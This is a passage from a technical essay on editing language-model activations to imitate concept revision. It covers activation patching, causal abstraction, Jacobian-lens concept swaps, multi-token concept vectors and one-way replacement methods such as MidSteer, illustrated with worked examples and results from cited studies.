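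*Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (2026), which also edits the vectors that represent individual tokens, found that erasure methods lowered accuracy much more when the model had to write an answer than when it had to choose from four options. A model can thus lose the ability to talk about a subject and still recognise the right answer, so a study that tests only written answers may wrongly conclude that the concept has been erased.

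## Copying an internal state between runs: activation patching

Erasing a concept leaves at most a neutral average in its place, whereas activation patching puts in a specific alternative. The researcher copies an activation from one run of a model into another and lets the second run finish. If the first run was about a dog and the second about a cat, the later layers may compute as though the second had also been about a dog. Because the copied activation comes from the model itself, the researcher doesn't have to work out beforehand which direction represents "dog" or how far along it the activation should lie.

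### The procedure

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, explain the procedure with a model that knows where landmarks are.

1. Write two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in".
2. Choose an activation to copy, for example the residual stream after layer 15 at the last token of the landmark's name.
3. Run the model on the Louvre prompt and store that activation.
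4. Run the model on the Colosseum prompt and, when the computation reaches the same place, overwrite the activation with the stored one.
5. Let the remaining layers run, and see how far the output has moved from "Rome" towards "Paris".
6. Repeat for other layers and positions.

The choice of prompts determines what the experiment can locate. Copying from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt shows where the model represents the language. Swapping "in the city of" for "in the country of" shows where it represents which fact to supply. Patching cannot detect anything that the two prompts share, because it replaces the shared part with itself. Patching between a cat prompt and a dog prompt can therefore show where the model represents the difference between cats and dogs, but not how it represents what they share as animals.

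Some studies make the second prompt by adding random noise to the landmark's tokens. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared this with swapping in a related name. With noise, factual recall in GPT-2 XL appeared concentrated around layer 16, with a peak two to five times as high as with name swaps. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, and they recommend swaps. Swaps are also better for studying concept revision because they replace one meaningful state with another.

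### Scoring a patch

A language model gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, before it turns these scores into probabilities. The usual measure of a patch is the difference between the logits of two answers, here "Rome" minus "Paris". Call the Colosseum prompt clean and the Louvre prompt corrupted. Suppose the difference is 3.0 on the clean prompt and −1.0 on the corrupted one, and that copying a clean activation into the corrupted run raises it to 2.0. The normalised score is

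$$\frac{\text{patched}-\text{corrupted}}{\text{clean}-\text{corrupted}}=\frac{2.0-(-1.0)}{3.0-(-1.0)}=0.75 .$$

A score of 1 means the patch fully restored the clean behaviour, and 0 means it had no effect. The score can also be negative. A patched difference of −2.0 would give a score of −0.25, meaning the activation pushes the model away from the right answer. Zhang and Nanda prefer logit differences partly because probabilities can miss such harmful components. The probability of "Rome" on the corrupted prompt is probably close to zero already, so it has little room to fall.

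Scores for different activations need not add up to 1, because a late activation already contains the results of earlier ones. A score of 0.75 therefore does not mean that the activation holds three quarters of the relevant information. The ratio also becomes unstable when the clean and corrupted differences are close together, so it is only useful when the model clearly prefers different answers on the clean and corrupted prompts.

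### Restoring a run and corrupting a run

Denoising copies a clean activation into a corrupted run to test whether that activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour. Noising copies a corrupted activation into a clean run to test whether the clean activation is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

These tests can disagree, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a component C that depends on two others, A and B. The table gives the result of patching A alone.

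| How C works | Restore A in a corrupted run | Corrupt A in a clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C needs both A and B | No change, because B is still wrong | The behaviour breaks |
| C needs either A or B | The behaviour returns | No change, because B is still right |

If a model can recognise insulin by two separate routes, corrupting one may not change the model's behaviour. A researcher who ran only that test might wrongly conclude that the model didn't use the concept along the corrupted route.

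Restoring one component can be sufficient to recover the right answer even when the model normally needs other components too. Suppose a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" by copying information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a single neuron detects the combination. Restoring that neuron alone brings back the right answer because its clean value already contains the result of the copying step. For the same reason, restoring the whole residual stream at a late layer often works but shows little about how the model got there.

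### Patching part of an activation

A whole activation contains far more than one concept. Subspace patching copies only the part that lies in a chosen set of directions. If $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto those directions, the edited activation is

$$h' = h_{\text{corrupted}} + P\,(h_{\text{clean}}-h_{\text{corrupted}}).$$

Tang, Jiang and colleagues tested this on Llama 3 8B in *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026). Their clean prompts gave twelve examples of one relation, such as countries and their capitals, followed by a question about a new item. The corrupted prompts broke the relation, for instance by shuffling the answers. Across 34 relations, they found the directions in which activations varied most closely with the correct answers. They then patched layer 30 at the position of the question.

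| What they copied from the clean run | Accuracy | Share of the gap restored |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40.0% | 0% |
| All 4,096 dimensions | 65.5% | 98.1% |
| The 73 chosen dimensions | 60.5% | 78.8% |
| The other 4,023 dimensions | 40.0% | 0% |

Accuracy on the clean prompts was 66.0%. The intervention in the last row is a strong control because it changes many more dimensions and still has no effect. The team also copied in the state for a different relation, and the model followed the new relation 58.8% of the time. With random directions, or directions fitted to an unrelated task, the model followed the new relation at most 3.3% of the time.

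It's less clear that the 73 dimensions represent the relation itself. Llama 3 8B has 32 layers, so the model has nearly finished its computation by layer 30, and these dimensions were the ones that best tracked the answers. They may hold much of the answer the model is about to give.

### Learning which directions to patch

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns directions by trying out patches, rather than choosing them by correlation. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* because earlier methods relied on brute-force search and assumed that each variable had its own set of neurons. DAS starts from a guess about the algorithm the model follows. For two-digit addition, one guess is that the model computes a "carry" variable, which is 1 when the units digits add up to more than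 9.

1. Take a base input such as 27 + 64, where the carry is 1 and the answer is 91, and a source input such as 18 + 11, where the carry is 0.
2. Work out what the guessed algorithm would give for the base input if its carry came from the source. Here that is 81.
3. Run the model on both inputs and rotate each activation with an orthogonal matrix $Q$, giving $z = Qh$.
4. Replace the first $k$ coordinates of the base's $z$ with the source's, rotate back, and let the model finish.
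5. Adjust $Q$ by gradient descent to make the output 81 more likely, keeping the model's own weights fixed.
6. After training on many pairs, count how often the patched model gives the algorithm's answer on new pairs. This is the interchange intervention accuracy.

The result is a subspace patch in which $P$ projects onto the first $k$ rows of $Q$. The researcher has to choose $k$, though *Interpretability at Scale* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to learn it as well.

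The original experiments found perfect matches for two relations: whether two things are equal, and whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "animal". The part of the activation that encoded entailment could be broken down into parts that encoded the identities of the words, but the part that encoded equality could not. So directions that behave like a single concept in a patching test may encode several simpler ones, and editing them may revise something other than the intended concept.

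### When a patch shows that a model uses a variable

One successful patch shows that an activation can change an output. To claim that the model uses a carry variable, a researcher needs the model to respond to many patches in the way the algorithm does. Causal abstraction is the theory of that correspondence. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the algorithm and the network as causal models, meaning sets of variables with a mechanism that computes each from others. Let $\tau$ translate states of the network $L$ into states of the algorithm $H$, and let $\omega$ translate interventions on one into interventions on the other. The algorithm abstracts the network if

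$$\tau(\text{Run}(L_i)) = \text{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

for every network intervention $i$ that $\omega$ covers. In other words, intervening on the network and translating the result gives the same state as making the matching intervention on the algorithm.

Their example is a task with two pairs of objects, where the answer is yes if both pairs match or both differ. A simple circuit computes $B_1$, which is 1 if the first pair match and 0 if they differ, and $B_2$, which does the same for the second pair. It answers yes when $B_1 = B_2$. A small network could do this task without any single neuron for $B_2$. If the second pair have values $a_3$ and $a_4$, two neurons might compute $\max(0, a_3-a_4)$ and $\max(0, a_4-a_3)$, which are equal exactly when the pair match. If a researcher copies those two outputs from a run where the pair differ into a run where they match, the network's answer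 should flip, just as the circuit's does when $B_2$ changes from 1 to 0. If every such replacement gives the predicted result, the researcher can say that the two neurons together play the role of $B_2$.

In trained networks, a variable is usually spread across many neurons, so researchers first use a function called an alignment map, such as the rotation in DAS, to express the activations in new coordinates. They also usually test only values that some real input produces, and accept high accuracy instead of a perfect match.

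### The objection from expressive alignment maps

The theory doesn't limit how complicated the alignment map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, without a limit, any algorithm with the right outputs abstracts any network under some fairly mild assumptions, mainly that different inputs always produce different activations, that at each layer some activation can produce each possible output, and that the network solves the task. In principle, the map can then do all the interesting computation itself. It can identify the exact input from the activation, work out what the algorithm would answer after the intervention, and pick an activation that makes the network give that answer.

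They also showed that powerful maps can do something similar in practice. On the task with two pairs of objects, a neural network used as the alignment map reached over 80% interchange intervention accuracy on a small network with random, untrained weights. On a task in which Pythia models must work out which of two people received something, they reached perfect interchange intervention accuracy on untrained models, which cannot do the task at all.

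One reply is to allow only simple maps, such as rotations. Rotations did much better here, since they came close to a perfect match only once Pythia had learned the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues share the intuition that this favours linear maps but say they can't justify it formally. Rotations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that even rotations can add something the model lacks.

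Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) weaken this reply in *Parasite Features*. They show that linear maps can create a variable that the model does not use. Such a map needs one direction that separates the inputs and another that changes the output, and it can join them even if the model never connects them. In a Pythia model, they learned a patch in which the gender of a sentence's subject controlled whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule.

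The carry variable is a more worrying case because researchers had proposed it as a real part of how models add. In Llama 3.1 8B, a rotation alone could not align it, but a rotation followed by a linear map on two coordinates could. When Sutter, Yao and colleagues removed those two dimensions, accuracy on addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random dimensions left it at about 99.1%. Patching the directions was enough to change the answer, but the model barely needed them to add. The team acknowledges that later layers may have made up for the loss, but this is still good evidence that the directions aren't the model's carry.

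In a different reply, Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and agree that such a network does, in a minimal sense, implement the algorithm. But they deny that every implementation explains the network's behaviour. People usually want to know what a system will do on inputs they have not tested, and a contrived map is unlikely to help with that. The map that Sutter, Minder and colleagues trained on one set of names failed on another, which partly supports this view.

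I think of generalisation as necessary here, but it isn't enough.

The patches in *Parasite Features* also worked on held-out examples, because these were of the same kind as the training examples. For an experiment on concept revision, a sensible standard is to fit the directions on some items, test them on clearly different items, and check by ablation that the model's behavior depends on those directions.

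### Reclassifying an item is not revising a concept

Even a patch that passes all these tests is more like correcting a belief than revising a concept. Suppose a prompt describes a cat, and a researcher patches in the state from a prompt about a dog. The model now handles this one animal as a dog, much like someone who hears that the animal in the basket is a dog and not a cat. That person has corrected a belief about one animal but still means the same things by "cat" and "dog".

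Geiger, Harding and Icard distinguish fixing a variable at a constant value from replacing the mechanism that computes it. In the circuit for pairs of objects, let the second pair be faces, with 1 for smiling and 0 for not smiling, so that $B_2$ means "these two faces have the same expression". Replacing its mechanism with one that makes $B_2$ equal 1 only when both its inputs are 1 gives a different concept, "both faces are smiling". The two concepts disagree only when neither face smiles, which happens in four of the circuit's sixteen possible cases.

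| Edit | Cases in which $B_2$ changes | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Set $B_2$ to 0 in one run where neither face smiles | 1 | One mistake about whether the faces match |
| Set $B_2$ to 0 in every run | 8 | The circuit never registers a match |
| Set $B_2$ to 0 whenever neither face smiles | 4 | The circuit uses "both smiling" instead of "same expression" |

Only the last edit refines the concept. The edit to every run is closer to eliminating it. In the single run, it is natural to say that $B_2$ misrepresents the faces, as Geiger, Harding and Icard say of a similar intervention. One could also say that the circuit correctly applied an odd concept, "same expression, except on this occasion". Geiger, Harding and Icard discuss a related puzzle, about a network that almost implements an algorithm, and suggest that the simpler description may explain more even though it counts one response as an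 error. By that standard, a single patch produces an error, and revising the concept requires a change that follows a pattern.

To imitate a changed concept in a language model, a patch therefore has to cover more ground.

A revised concept should apply everywhere the concept occurs. When a model reads a text about a cat, it represents the animal at many token positions, including "cat", "it" and "her fur", and later layers can read from any of them. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, copying the clean state at the question's position had almost no effect before layer 15, probably because later layers still read the corrupted examples elsewhere in the prompt. The revision should also apply in every new prompt and to each token the model writes.

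Later layers may restore the old classification from positions that the patch did not change. The researcher therefore has to repeat the edit at each layer where this can happen, refitting it each time as in concept scrubbing.

**A fixed rule.** In an ordinary patch, the new value comes from a source run that the researcher picked. If somebody reads each prompt and decides which items to patch, that person is drawing the new distinction and the model is not. A rule removes this choice. If the columns of $U$ are orthonormal directions for the concept, the edit becomes

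$$h' = h + U\big(g(U^{\top}h,\, s) - U^{\top}h\big),$$

where $s$ is the model's own reading of whatever the new boundary depends on, and $g$ is a function that the researcher fixes in advance. To move the Sun out of "planet", for example, $s$ could be a reading of whether a body orbits the Sun. The choice of $g$ determines the kind of revision. A constant $g$ removes the distinction, a $g$ that depends on $s$ redraws the boundary, and a $g$ that exchanges the readings for two concepts gives a coordinate swap. The rule can use only distinctions that the model already represents, and the researcher should test it on items that played no part in fitting it.

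A rule like this still changes only part of the concept. Sutter, Yao and colleagues separate a feature's input side, which determines the value each input receives, from its output side, which determines how that value affects the answer. The rule changes which bodies count as planets, but the later layers process "planet" as before. That may be enough to imitate refinement, but not the move from dephlogisticated air to oxygen, in which chemists also changed what followed from calling a gas by either name. To imitate that move, a researcher would also have to change the later computation, by editing the weights or adding further edits downstream.

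## Replacing one concept with another

A patch copies in whatever the other run's activation contained along the chosen directions. A concept swap is more specific, because it measures how much of two concepts an activation contains and exchanges the two amounts. For example, swapping "spider" and "ant" in the activations for a text about a spider makes later layers process the text with "ant" in place of "spider". If the model then outputs "ant" instead of "spider" and also outputs that the animal has six legs, the edit has replaced at least some of what the word stood for and not only the word.

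### Lens vectors

The best-known swaps come from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic published in July 2026. They find concept directions with a tool they call the Jacobian lens, which gives one direction for each vocabulary token at every layer.

A Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives. This one records how much each number in the final residual stream changes when a researcher nudges each number in the activation at layer $\ell$. On a single prompt, the result mixes the model's general tendency to mention a concept with the use that this prompt happens to make of it. To isolate the general tendency, the team averages over a thousand prompts of ordinary text, over every position $t$ where the nudge could happen and over every position $t'$ from there on:

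$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right],\qquad t'\ge t .$$

The model's unembedding matrix $W_U$ turns the final residual stream into a score for each token. The lens vector for a token is that token's row of $W_U J_\ell$. To a first approximation, it is the direction in which a small change at layer $\ell$ most increases the model's tendency to produce that token, immediately or later in the text, averaged over many contexts.

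Researchers can also use the lens to read an activation. They multiply the activation by $J_\ell$, normalise the result, apply $W_U$ and list the highest-scoring tokens. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face site, does this with the small open model Gemma 3 4B and a prompt about "the animal that spins webs". "Spiders" tops the list at layers 22 to 24 of 34, although the word is not in the prompt.

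### The exchange

Let $v_s$ be the lens vector of the source concept, which the swap removes, and $v_t$ the lens vector of the target concept, which replaces it. These two vectors are the columns of a matrix $V$. The swap has three steps.

1. Read the coordinates $c = V^{+}h$, where $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse. These are the amounts of $v_s$ and $v_t$ that together come closest to rebuilding the activation $h$.
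2. Exchange the two numbers, which gives $\sigma(c)$.
3. Write the difference back: $h' = h + V(\sigma(c)-c)$.

If $v_s=(1,0)$, $v_t=(0.6,0.8)$ and the activation is $h=(4,1)$, the coordinates of $h$ are 3.25 and 1.25, since $3.25\,(1,0)+1.25\,(0.6,0.8)=(4,1)$. The dot products of $h$ with the two vectors are 4 and 3.2 instead, because the vectors are not orthogonal and each dot product includes a contribution from the other vector. Exchanging the coordinates changes the activation to $1.25\,(1,0)+3.25\,(0.6,0.8)=(3.2,2.6)$.

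The activation has length $\sqrt{17}$ both before and after the swap. When the two vectors are equally long, the swap is a reflection, the same operation as directional ablation with $a=2$ along the direction of $v_s-v_t$. It therefore destroys no information, and it works only because the later layers are frozen and still use the old directions.

Reflecting twice restores the original, so repeating the exchange at the next layer would undo it. In their reasoning experiments, Gurnee and colleagues instead clamped the coordinates, or held them at chosen values, at every token position across a band of middle layers. This partly meets the requirement that a revised concept apply wherever the model might look it up.

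### Naming the new concept

The simplest test is whether the model reports the swapped-in concept. Gurnee and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then to name it in one word. In one case the model had settled on soccer, and when they replaced "Soccer" with "Rugby", it answered rugby. They repeated this across fourteen categories, always choosing a replacement outside the model's ten most likely answers. The replacement reached the top five outputs in 88% of trials.

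The result partly follows from how a lens vector is defined, as a direction that makes the model output a particular word. Similar control is easy to achieve in other models. In 18 of the 19 open models in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026), adding a word's lens vector about halfway through the layers made that word the top candidate out of 1,500 for 92–100% of the words tested.

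A more informative test uses concept vectors computed without the lens. Gurnee and colleagues averaged the model's activation on requests such as "Tell me about soccer" and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They then split each vector into the part that a positive combination of 16 lens vectors could reproduce, which they call its J-space component, and the remainder. With edits scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space component put the new concept in the top five in 59% of trials, while swapping the remainder did so in 5%, although the remainder holds about 93% of the vector's variance. That 5% disappeared when the team clamped the lens coordinates to their original values, so the remainder had worked only by causing later layers to represent the new concept in lens coordinates.

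Variance is therefore a poor guide to which part of a concept vector matters, at least for the model's reports. An edit can change most of what distinguishes soccer from rugby in the activations without changing the answer.

### Inferences that follow the swap

Prompts in which the concept is only an intermediate step can test whether replacing it changes more than the model's report of the concept. For example, neither the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is" nor its answer, 8, mentions a spider. After the team replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the model answered 6.

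Another case is stronger evidence that the vectors represent more than English words. When asked in Chinese for the opposite of "small", the model answered with the Chinese for "big". After the team swapped the vectors for the English words "big" and "bigger" with those for "long" and "longer", the model answered with the Chinese for "long". The computation that produced the Chinese answer therefore used vectors with English labels.

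The team tested the swap on 50 factual questions with one unstated step, choosing each new concept at random from the same category as the original. The new concept's answer became the most likely output in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

These successes could come from a shortcut. If the "spider" vector overlaps with the "8" vector, and the "ant" vector with the "6" vector, swapping spider for ant would add some "6" directly, without any inference about ants. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by also swapping the answers at different depths. Swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier than swapping the answer, by about 17% of the model's depth, which suggests the model used the concept before it worked out the answer.

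Neel Nanda, whom Anthropic invited to comment, considers a subtler version of the objection in *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*. The model might have a direction for a general "Frenchness", which gives "France" when combined with a direction for countries and "Paris" when combined with one for capitals. The swap would then replace a set of associations, and the model would never look up the capital of a country it had identified. Nanda thinks this unlikely because of the difference in depth. But in a reproduction on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, swapping the answer worked about as well as swapping the intermediate on some prompts, so the objection stands for those prompts.

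The team repeated the test on 90 questions with directions found by averaging activations, as before. Swapping the J-space components redirected 61% of answers, about the same as swapping the raw lens vectors (60%). Swapping the remainder redirected 28%, which fell to 6% when the team clamped the lens coordinates.

A single correct inference is weak evidence that a concept has been replaced, because a concept supports many inferences. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, describes the case that comes closest to replacement. The researchers used the same edit in four prompts to replace "France" with "China", and the model gave Beijing as the capital, Chinese as the language, Asia as the continent and the yuan as the currency. All four computations must therefore have read the country from a shared place.

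The swap worked less well in a systematic test on countries, months, animals and number words, with four questions about each kind. It made the right answer for the new concept rank first in 76 of 192 trials, and doubling its strength raised that to 101. Swaps mostly failed where the original concept's lens vector was only weakly active before the swap. They worked most reliably for countries and poorly for number words. Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the poor results with number words: the model may calculate with small integers in some other way, or its representation of them may not align with the vectors for the number words. Nanda adds that errors in a lens vector do more harm in an edit than in a readout, because the edit removes only part of the concept and also pushes the activation along whatever the vector contains by mistake.

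### Processing that does not follow

Replacing a concept leaves some of the model's uses of it unchanged. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish that never named the language, and replaced "Spanish" with "French" across the tokens of the accompanying question. They did the same with the length of a line of text, replacing every number in the forties with the matching number in the sixties. The table gives one example of each.

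| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the passage's language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the currency used before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway, with a French sentence inserted | Yes | Yes |
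| Say how many characters the line has | 46 | 65 |
| Give the first letter of that number | F | S |
| Continue the text, breaking lines at the same width | Breaks at about the right place | Breaks at the same place |

The pattern held across eight passages for language and eleven for line length. The same edit did change the author and the currency, which suggests that the model did not keep writing Spanish just because later layers could read the language from the unedited passage. In the line-length test, the swap covered every position, and the line breaks still did not move.

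"Spanish" appeared in the lens readout about equally often in all the language tasks, including those the swap did not affect. So the concept can be present in lens form while the model relies on another representation of the same fact. For line length, the numbers appeared in lens form only when the question required them.

The researchers conclude that reporting a fact, or putting it to some new use, goes through the J-space, while well-practised skills such as continuing a text bypass it. Consistent with this, deleting the most active lens vectors made two-step reasoning collapse, but the model could still classify sentiment and extract answers from a passage. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot predict which tasks will depend on the J-space. These results complicate using a swap as a model of concept revision, because an agent with a swapped concept could describe its task and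 plan in the new terms while its routine behaviour continued to track the old concept.

A swap also ignores how concepts relate to each other. The lens represents an activation as a loose collection of concepts, so a readout with "spider", "ant" and "eight" does not show which animal has eight legs. In a text that compares the two animals, swapping their coordinates cannot change one without changing the other, unless the model represents them at different token positions.

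### Concepts longer than one token

Each lens vector corresponds to a single token, so most concepts useful for an experiment on revision, such as "dephlogisticated air", have no lens vector. Averaging the vectors of a phrase's tokens does not solve this, because "black hole" and "hole black" would get the same vector.

Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, use the model itself to build a concept's vector. They ask it to remember the concept, follow this with an unrelated sentence about Paris, and record the activations during that sentence. They subtract what is common to all concepts to get the concept's vector, then convert it to whichever layer they want to edit. To check the method, they split 500 single-token words in two, as in "air" and "port", and derived a vector for each word from its pieces. On all five open models, this vector was closest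 to the original word's lens vector in at least 98% of cases, compared with at most 67% for simpler combinations of the pieces.

The swap experiment uses 1,200 pairs of incomplete sentences. Each sentence hints at a concept without naming it, and its completion depends on that concept. For example, to complete a sentence about the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light, the model must infer "black hole" to reach the answer "event horizon". The other sentence in the pair has the same form but a different hidden concept. Swapping in both directions gives 2,400 trials per model. A trial counts as a clean swap if the new concept's answer enters the model's ten most likely outputs and the old answer drops out of them. The table gives the percentage of clean swaps.

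| Model | Remove old, add new | Add new only | Remove old only | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38.2 | 22.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 44.2 | 31.8 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen3 14B | 41.9 | 24.8 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 15.7 | 6.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 59.0 | 54.9 | 1.5 | 0.8 |

Removing the old concept suppressed the old answer, which stayed in the top ten in 30–43% of trials, compared with about 90% or more after a random edit. But it brought up the new answer hardly more often than a random edit did. Adding the new concept without removing the old one brought up the new answer much more often, but in the four smaller models it left the old answer in the top ten in 26–49% of trials. Replacing a concept therefore requires both removing the old one and adding the new one.

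Even so, most swaps failed on four of the five models, although any place in the top ten counted as a success. Some of these failures may not be due to the edit. Gong and colleagues point out that a model may not use a concept to reach its answer, even when the sentence implies that concept.

### From the country to its capital

Huang and Wang (2026) separate a word from a concept more sharply in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, a study of models that take images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B the Canadian flag and asked either which country it belonged to or what that country's capital was, then tried to replace Canada with Australia inside the model.

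Exchanging the coordinates of the two country names changed the model's first answer to "Australia", but its second answer remained "Ottawa", the original country's capital.

A broader edit changed both. For each country, Huang and Wang looked for the 25 lens vectors that together best reconstructed what was distinctive about the activation for its flag. For Canada, the vectors with the largest weights included "Canada" and "Canadian" but also "maple". They then replaced the activation's components along those directions with the corresponding components from a run on the Australian flag. After this subspace patching with directions from the lens, the model answered "Canberra".

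Across all the country pairs, five such directions per country were enough to redirect nearly every capital. About eight directions that covered only ways of writing the country's name, including translations, redirected fewer than half, so the associations carried more of the concept than additional names for it did.

The copied part may contain some of the answer, because it comes from a run in which the model was about to say "Canberra". Huang and Wang excluded the names of capitals when they chose directions, which reduces this risk but cannot remove it, since directions overlap.

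They then asked seven questions about each country. When they replaced Ireland with Tunisia, the capital became Tunis and the currency code TND, but the internet domain and telephone calling code did not change to Tunisia's. Calling codes remained the least reliable across 51 pairs, even with the largest sets of directions. Replacing the whole activation changed every answer, so the missing information was in the activation but outside the chosen directions.

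Longer chains were harder still. Replacing Canada with Greece correctly changed the answer to a question about the region containing the capital from "Ottawa, Ontario" to "Athens, Attica". But replacing Denmark with Jamaica changed the answer to a question about the capital's airport code from CPH to SIN, which is Singapore's code. Editing the directions for the capital as well as the country improved the results.

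A further experiment tested whether the model needed the country directions. Copying the values along 35 of them from a run with the flag into a run with a plain grey image recovered the right capital about 85% of the time. But replacing those values with their grey-image values in a normal run rarely disrupted the answer, so the model had other ways to reach it. Across nine models, the larger ones in each family depended less on these directions. This suggests that narrow swaps may work less well on the largest models, where the old concept may survive alongside the new one.

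### Replacing in one direction

A coordinate swap is symmetric. If a model's "horse" and "motorcycle" trade places, a text about horses becomes one about motorcycles, and vice versa. When chemists gave up the concept of dephlogisticated air, the change went in only one direction, since they came to treat dephlogisticated air as oxygen but not the reverse.

MidSteer, the method of Gaintseva and colleagues, replaces in one direction. They begin with a two-way version of LEACE that reverses the covariance between the activations $X$ and a concept's labels $Z$, so that

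$$\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),Z)=-\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z).$$

This suits a concept and its opposite, which divide the data between them. Horses and motorcycles do not, since most texts concern neither. For such pairs MidSteer requires

$$\operatorname{Cov}(f(X),Z_1)=\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_2),$$

where $Z_1$ marks inputs about the old concept and $Z_2$ inputs about the new one. After the edit, the activations vary with the presence of horses as they used to vary with the presence of motorcycles. Among the affine edits that meet this condition, MidSteer is the one that changes the activations least.

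Write $u_1$ and $u_2$ for the two covariances on the right-hand side, $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_1)$ and $\operatorname{Cov}(X,Z_2)$. If the activations' covariance matrix $\Sigma_{XX}$ is invertible, the solution for one pair of concepts simplifies to

$$f(x) = x + (u_2-u_1)\,\frac{u_1^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}(x-\mu)}{u_1^{\top}\Sigma_{XX}^{-1}u_1}.$$

The fraction is the amount that LEACE would subtract along $u_1$. MidSteer subtracts the same amount and adds it along $u_2$. If $u_2$ is zero, MidSteer only erases the first concept.

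Suppose the activations have zero mean and identity covariance, with $u_1=(1,0)$ and $u_2=(0,1)$. A coordinate swap exchanges $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. MidSteer sends $(x_1,x_2)$ to $(0,\,x_1+x_2)$, so it moves $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$ and leaves $(0,1)$ unchanged. This merges the old concept into the new one, and no probe can separate the two inputs afterward. When the two concepts correlate, the concepts separate less cleanly, and the edit also shifts inputs about the new concept.

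Gaintseva and colleagues compared three methods in an image generator, and all three turned requested horses into motorcycles about equally well. When the request was for a motorcycle, the two symmetric methods drew horses instead, and a score for how well the pictures matched "motorcycle" fell from 70.7 to about 53. Under the third method, MidSteer, the score remained at 70.7.

One MidSteer experiment replaced toxicity with helpfulness in Llama 2 7B. At the highest strength in the main comparison, MidSteer lowered a toxicity score from 0.371 to 0.281, while the two-way version of LEACE lowered it to 0.346. The helpfulness score stayed at 0.117, so the edit weakened the old concept without measurably strengthening the new one. These scores measure only how much of each concept appears in the output, so a story about motorcycles that eat hay could still score well.

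### How much has to follow

An earlier attempt to change concepts, by editing a model's weights, shows how much a model's definition of a concept can differ from its judgements about what the concept covers. In *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models*, Wang, Mao and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark called ConceptEdit from 452 concepts and 8,767 instances. They gave each concept the definition of another, so that a publisher might become a "very tall building", and edited the model until it completed "The definition of publisher is" with the new definition. They then tested whether the model still classified things it had counted as publishers, such as Victoria University Press, as publishers.

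With ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 2 7B learned the new definition perfectly but changed less than 1% of its judgements about instances. ROME and MEMIT, which make targeted changes to the weights of one or a few layers, changed 31–36% of them. An edited model could therefore define a publisher as a very tall building and still classify publishers as before.

So a new name or definition is not enough to count as a replaced concept. Requiring every inference to follow would be too strict, since an unedited model also gets some facts about Tunisia wrong. It is fairer to compare the edited model with the same model when it is given the new concept without an edit. The test should use questions that the unedited model answers correctly when the prompt names Tunisia or shows its flag, and whose correct answers differ between the two concepts. If France has become Germany, for example, asking for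 the continent is no use because both are in Europe. The measure is then the share of answers that match the new concept after the edit, and Huang and Wang's replacement of the whole activation provides a useful ceiling for it.

Some inferences should count for more than others in judging whether one concept has replaced another. If a model's "dephlogisticated air" has become "oxygen", it matters a great deal whether the model now predicts that a burning body takes something up from the air, and very little whether it outputs the right chemist's birthplace. The model must also drop the old conclusions. If it ranks "takes something up" first and "gives something off" second, it has gained the new concept without losing the old one, as in many of Gong and colleagues' add-only trials.

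Even a swap that passed such a test would differ from what the chemists did. Replacing France with China works because the model already has a concept of China, with its capital and currency attached, and the edit makes later layers use that concept. A student who already knows about oxygen makes the same kind of replacement when reading about dephlogisticated air in an old book. Lavoisier had to work out what followed from the new concept, and no part of a swap corresponds to that.

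## Splitting one concept into two

A swap works because the model already has a second concept to replace the first. Splitting starts with one concept that serves two functions, and the edit has to provide a separate concept for each.

Splitting a concept is harder than removing one, which takes labels for a single distinction and one formula applied to every activation. For a split, the two kinds of case must differ somewhere in the activations, because an edit that depends only on the activation can't treat identical activations differently. The edit also needs a rule for deciding which half applies in each case. The later layers must then respond differently to the two halves, or the split won't change the model's behaviour.

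The concepts produced by a split may also need further revision. Votsis points out that when astronomers divided the wandering stars into planets, satellites and stars, they also grouped the Sun with the fixed stars. On this view, splitting a concept involves expanding and contracting what concepts apply to, and the people who build neural networks have no systematic method for doing either to a feature. Activation edits might provide one.

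### Subtracting, separating and gating

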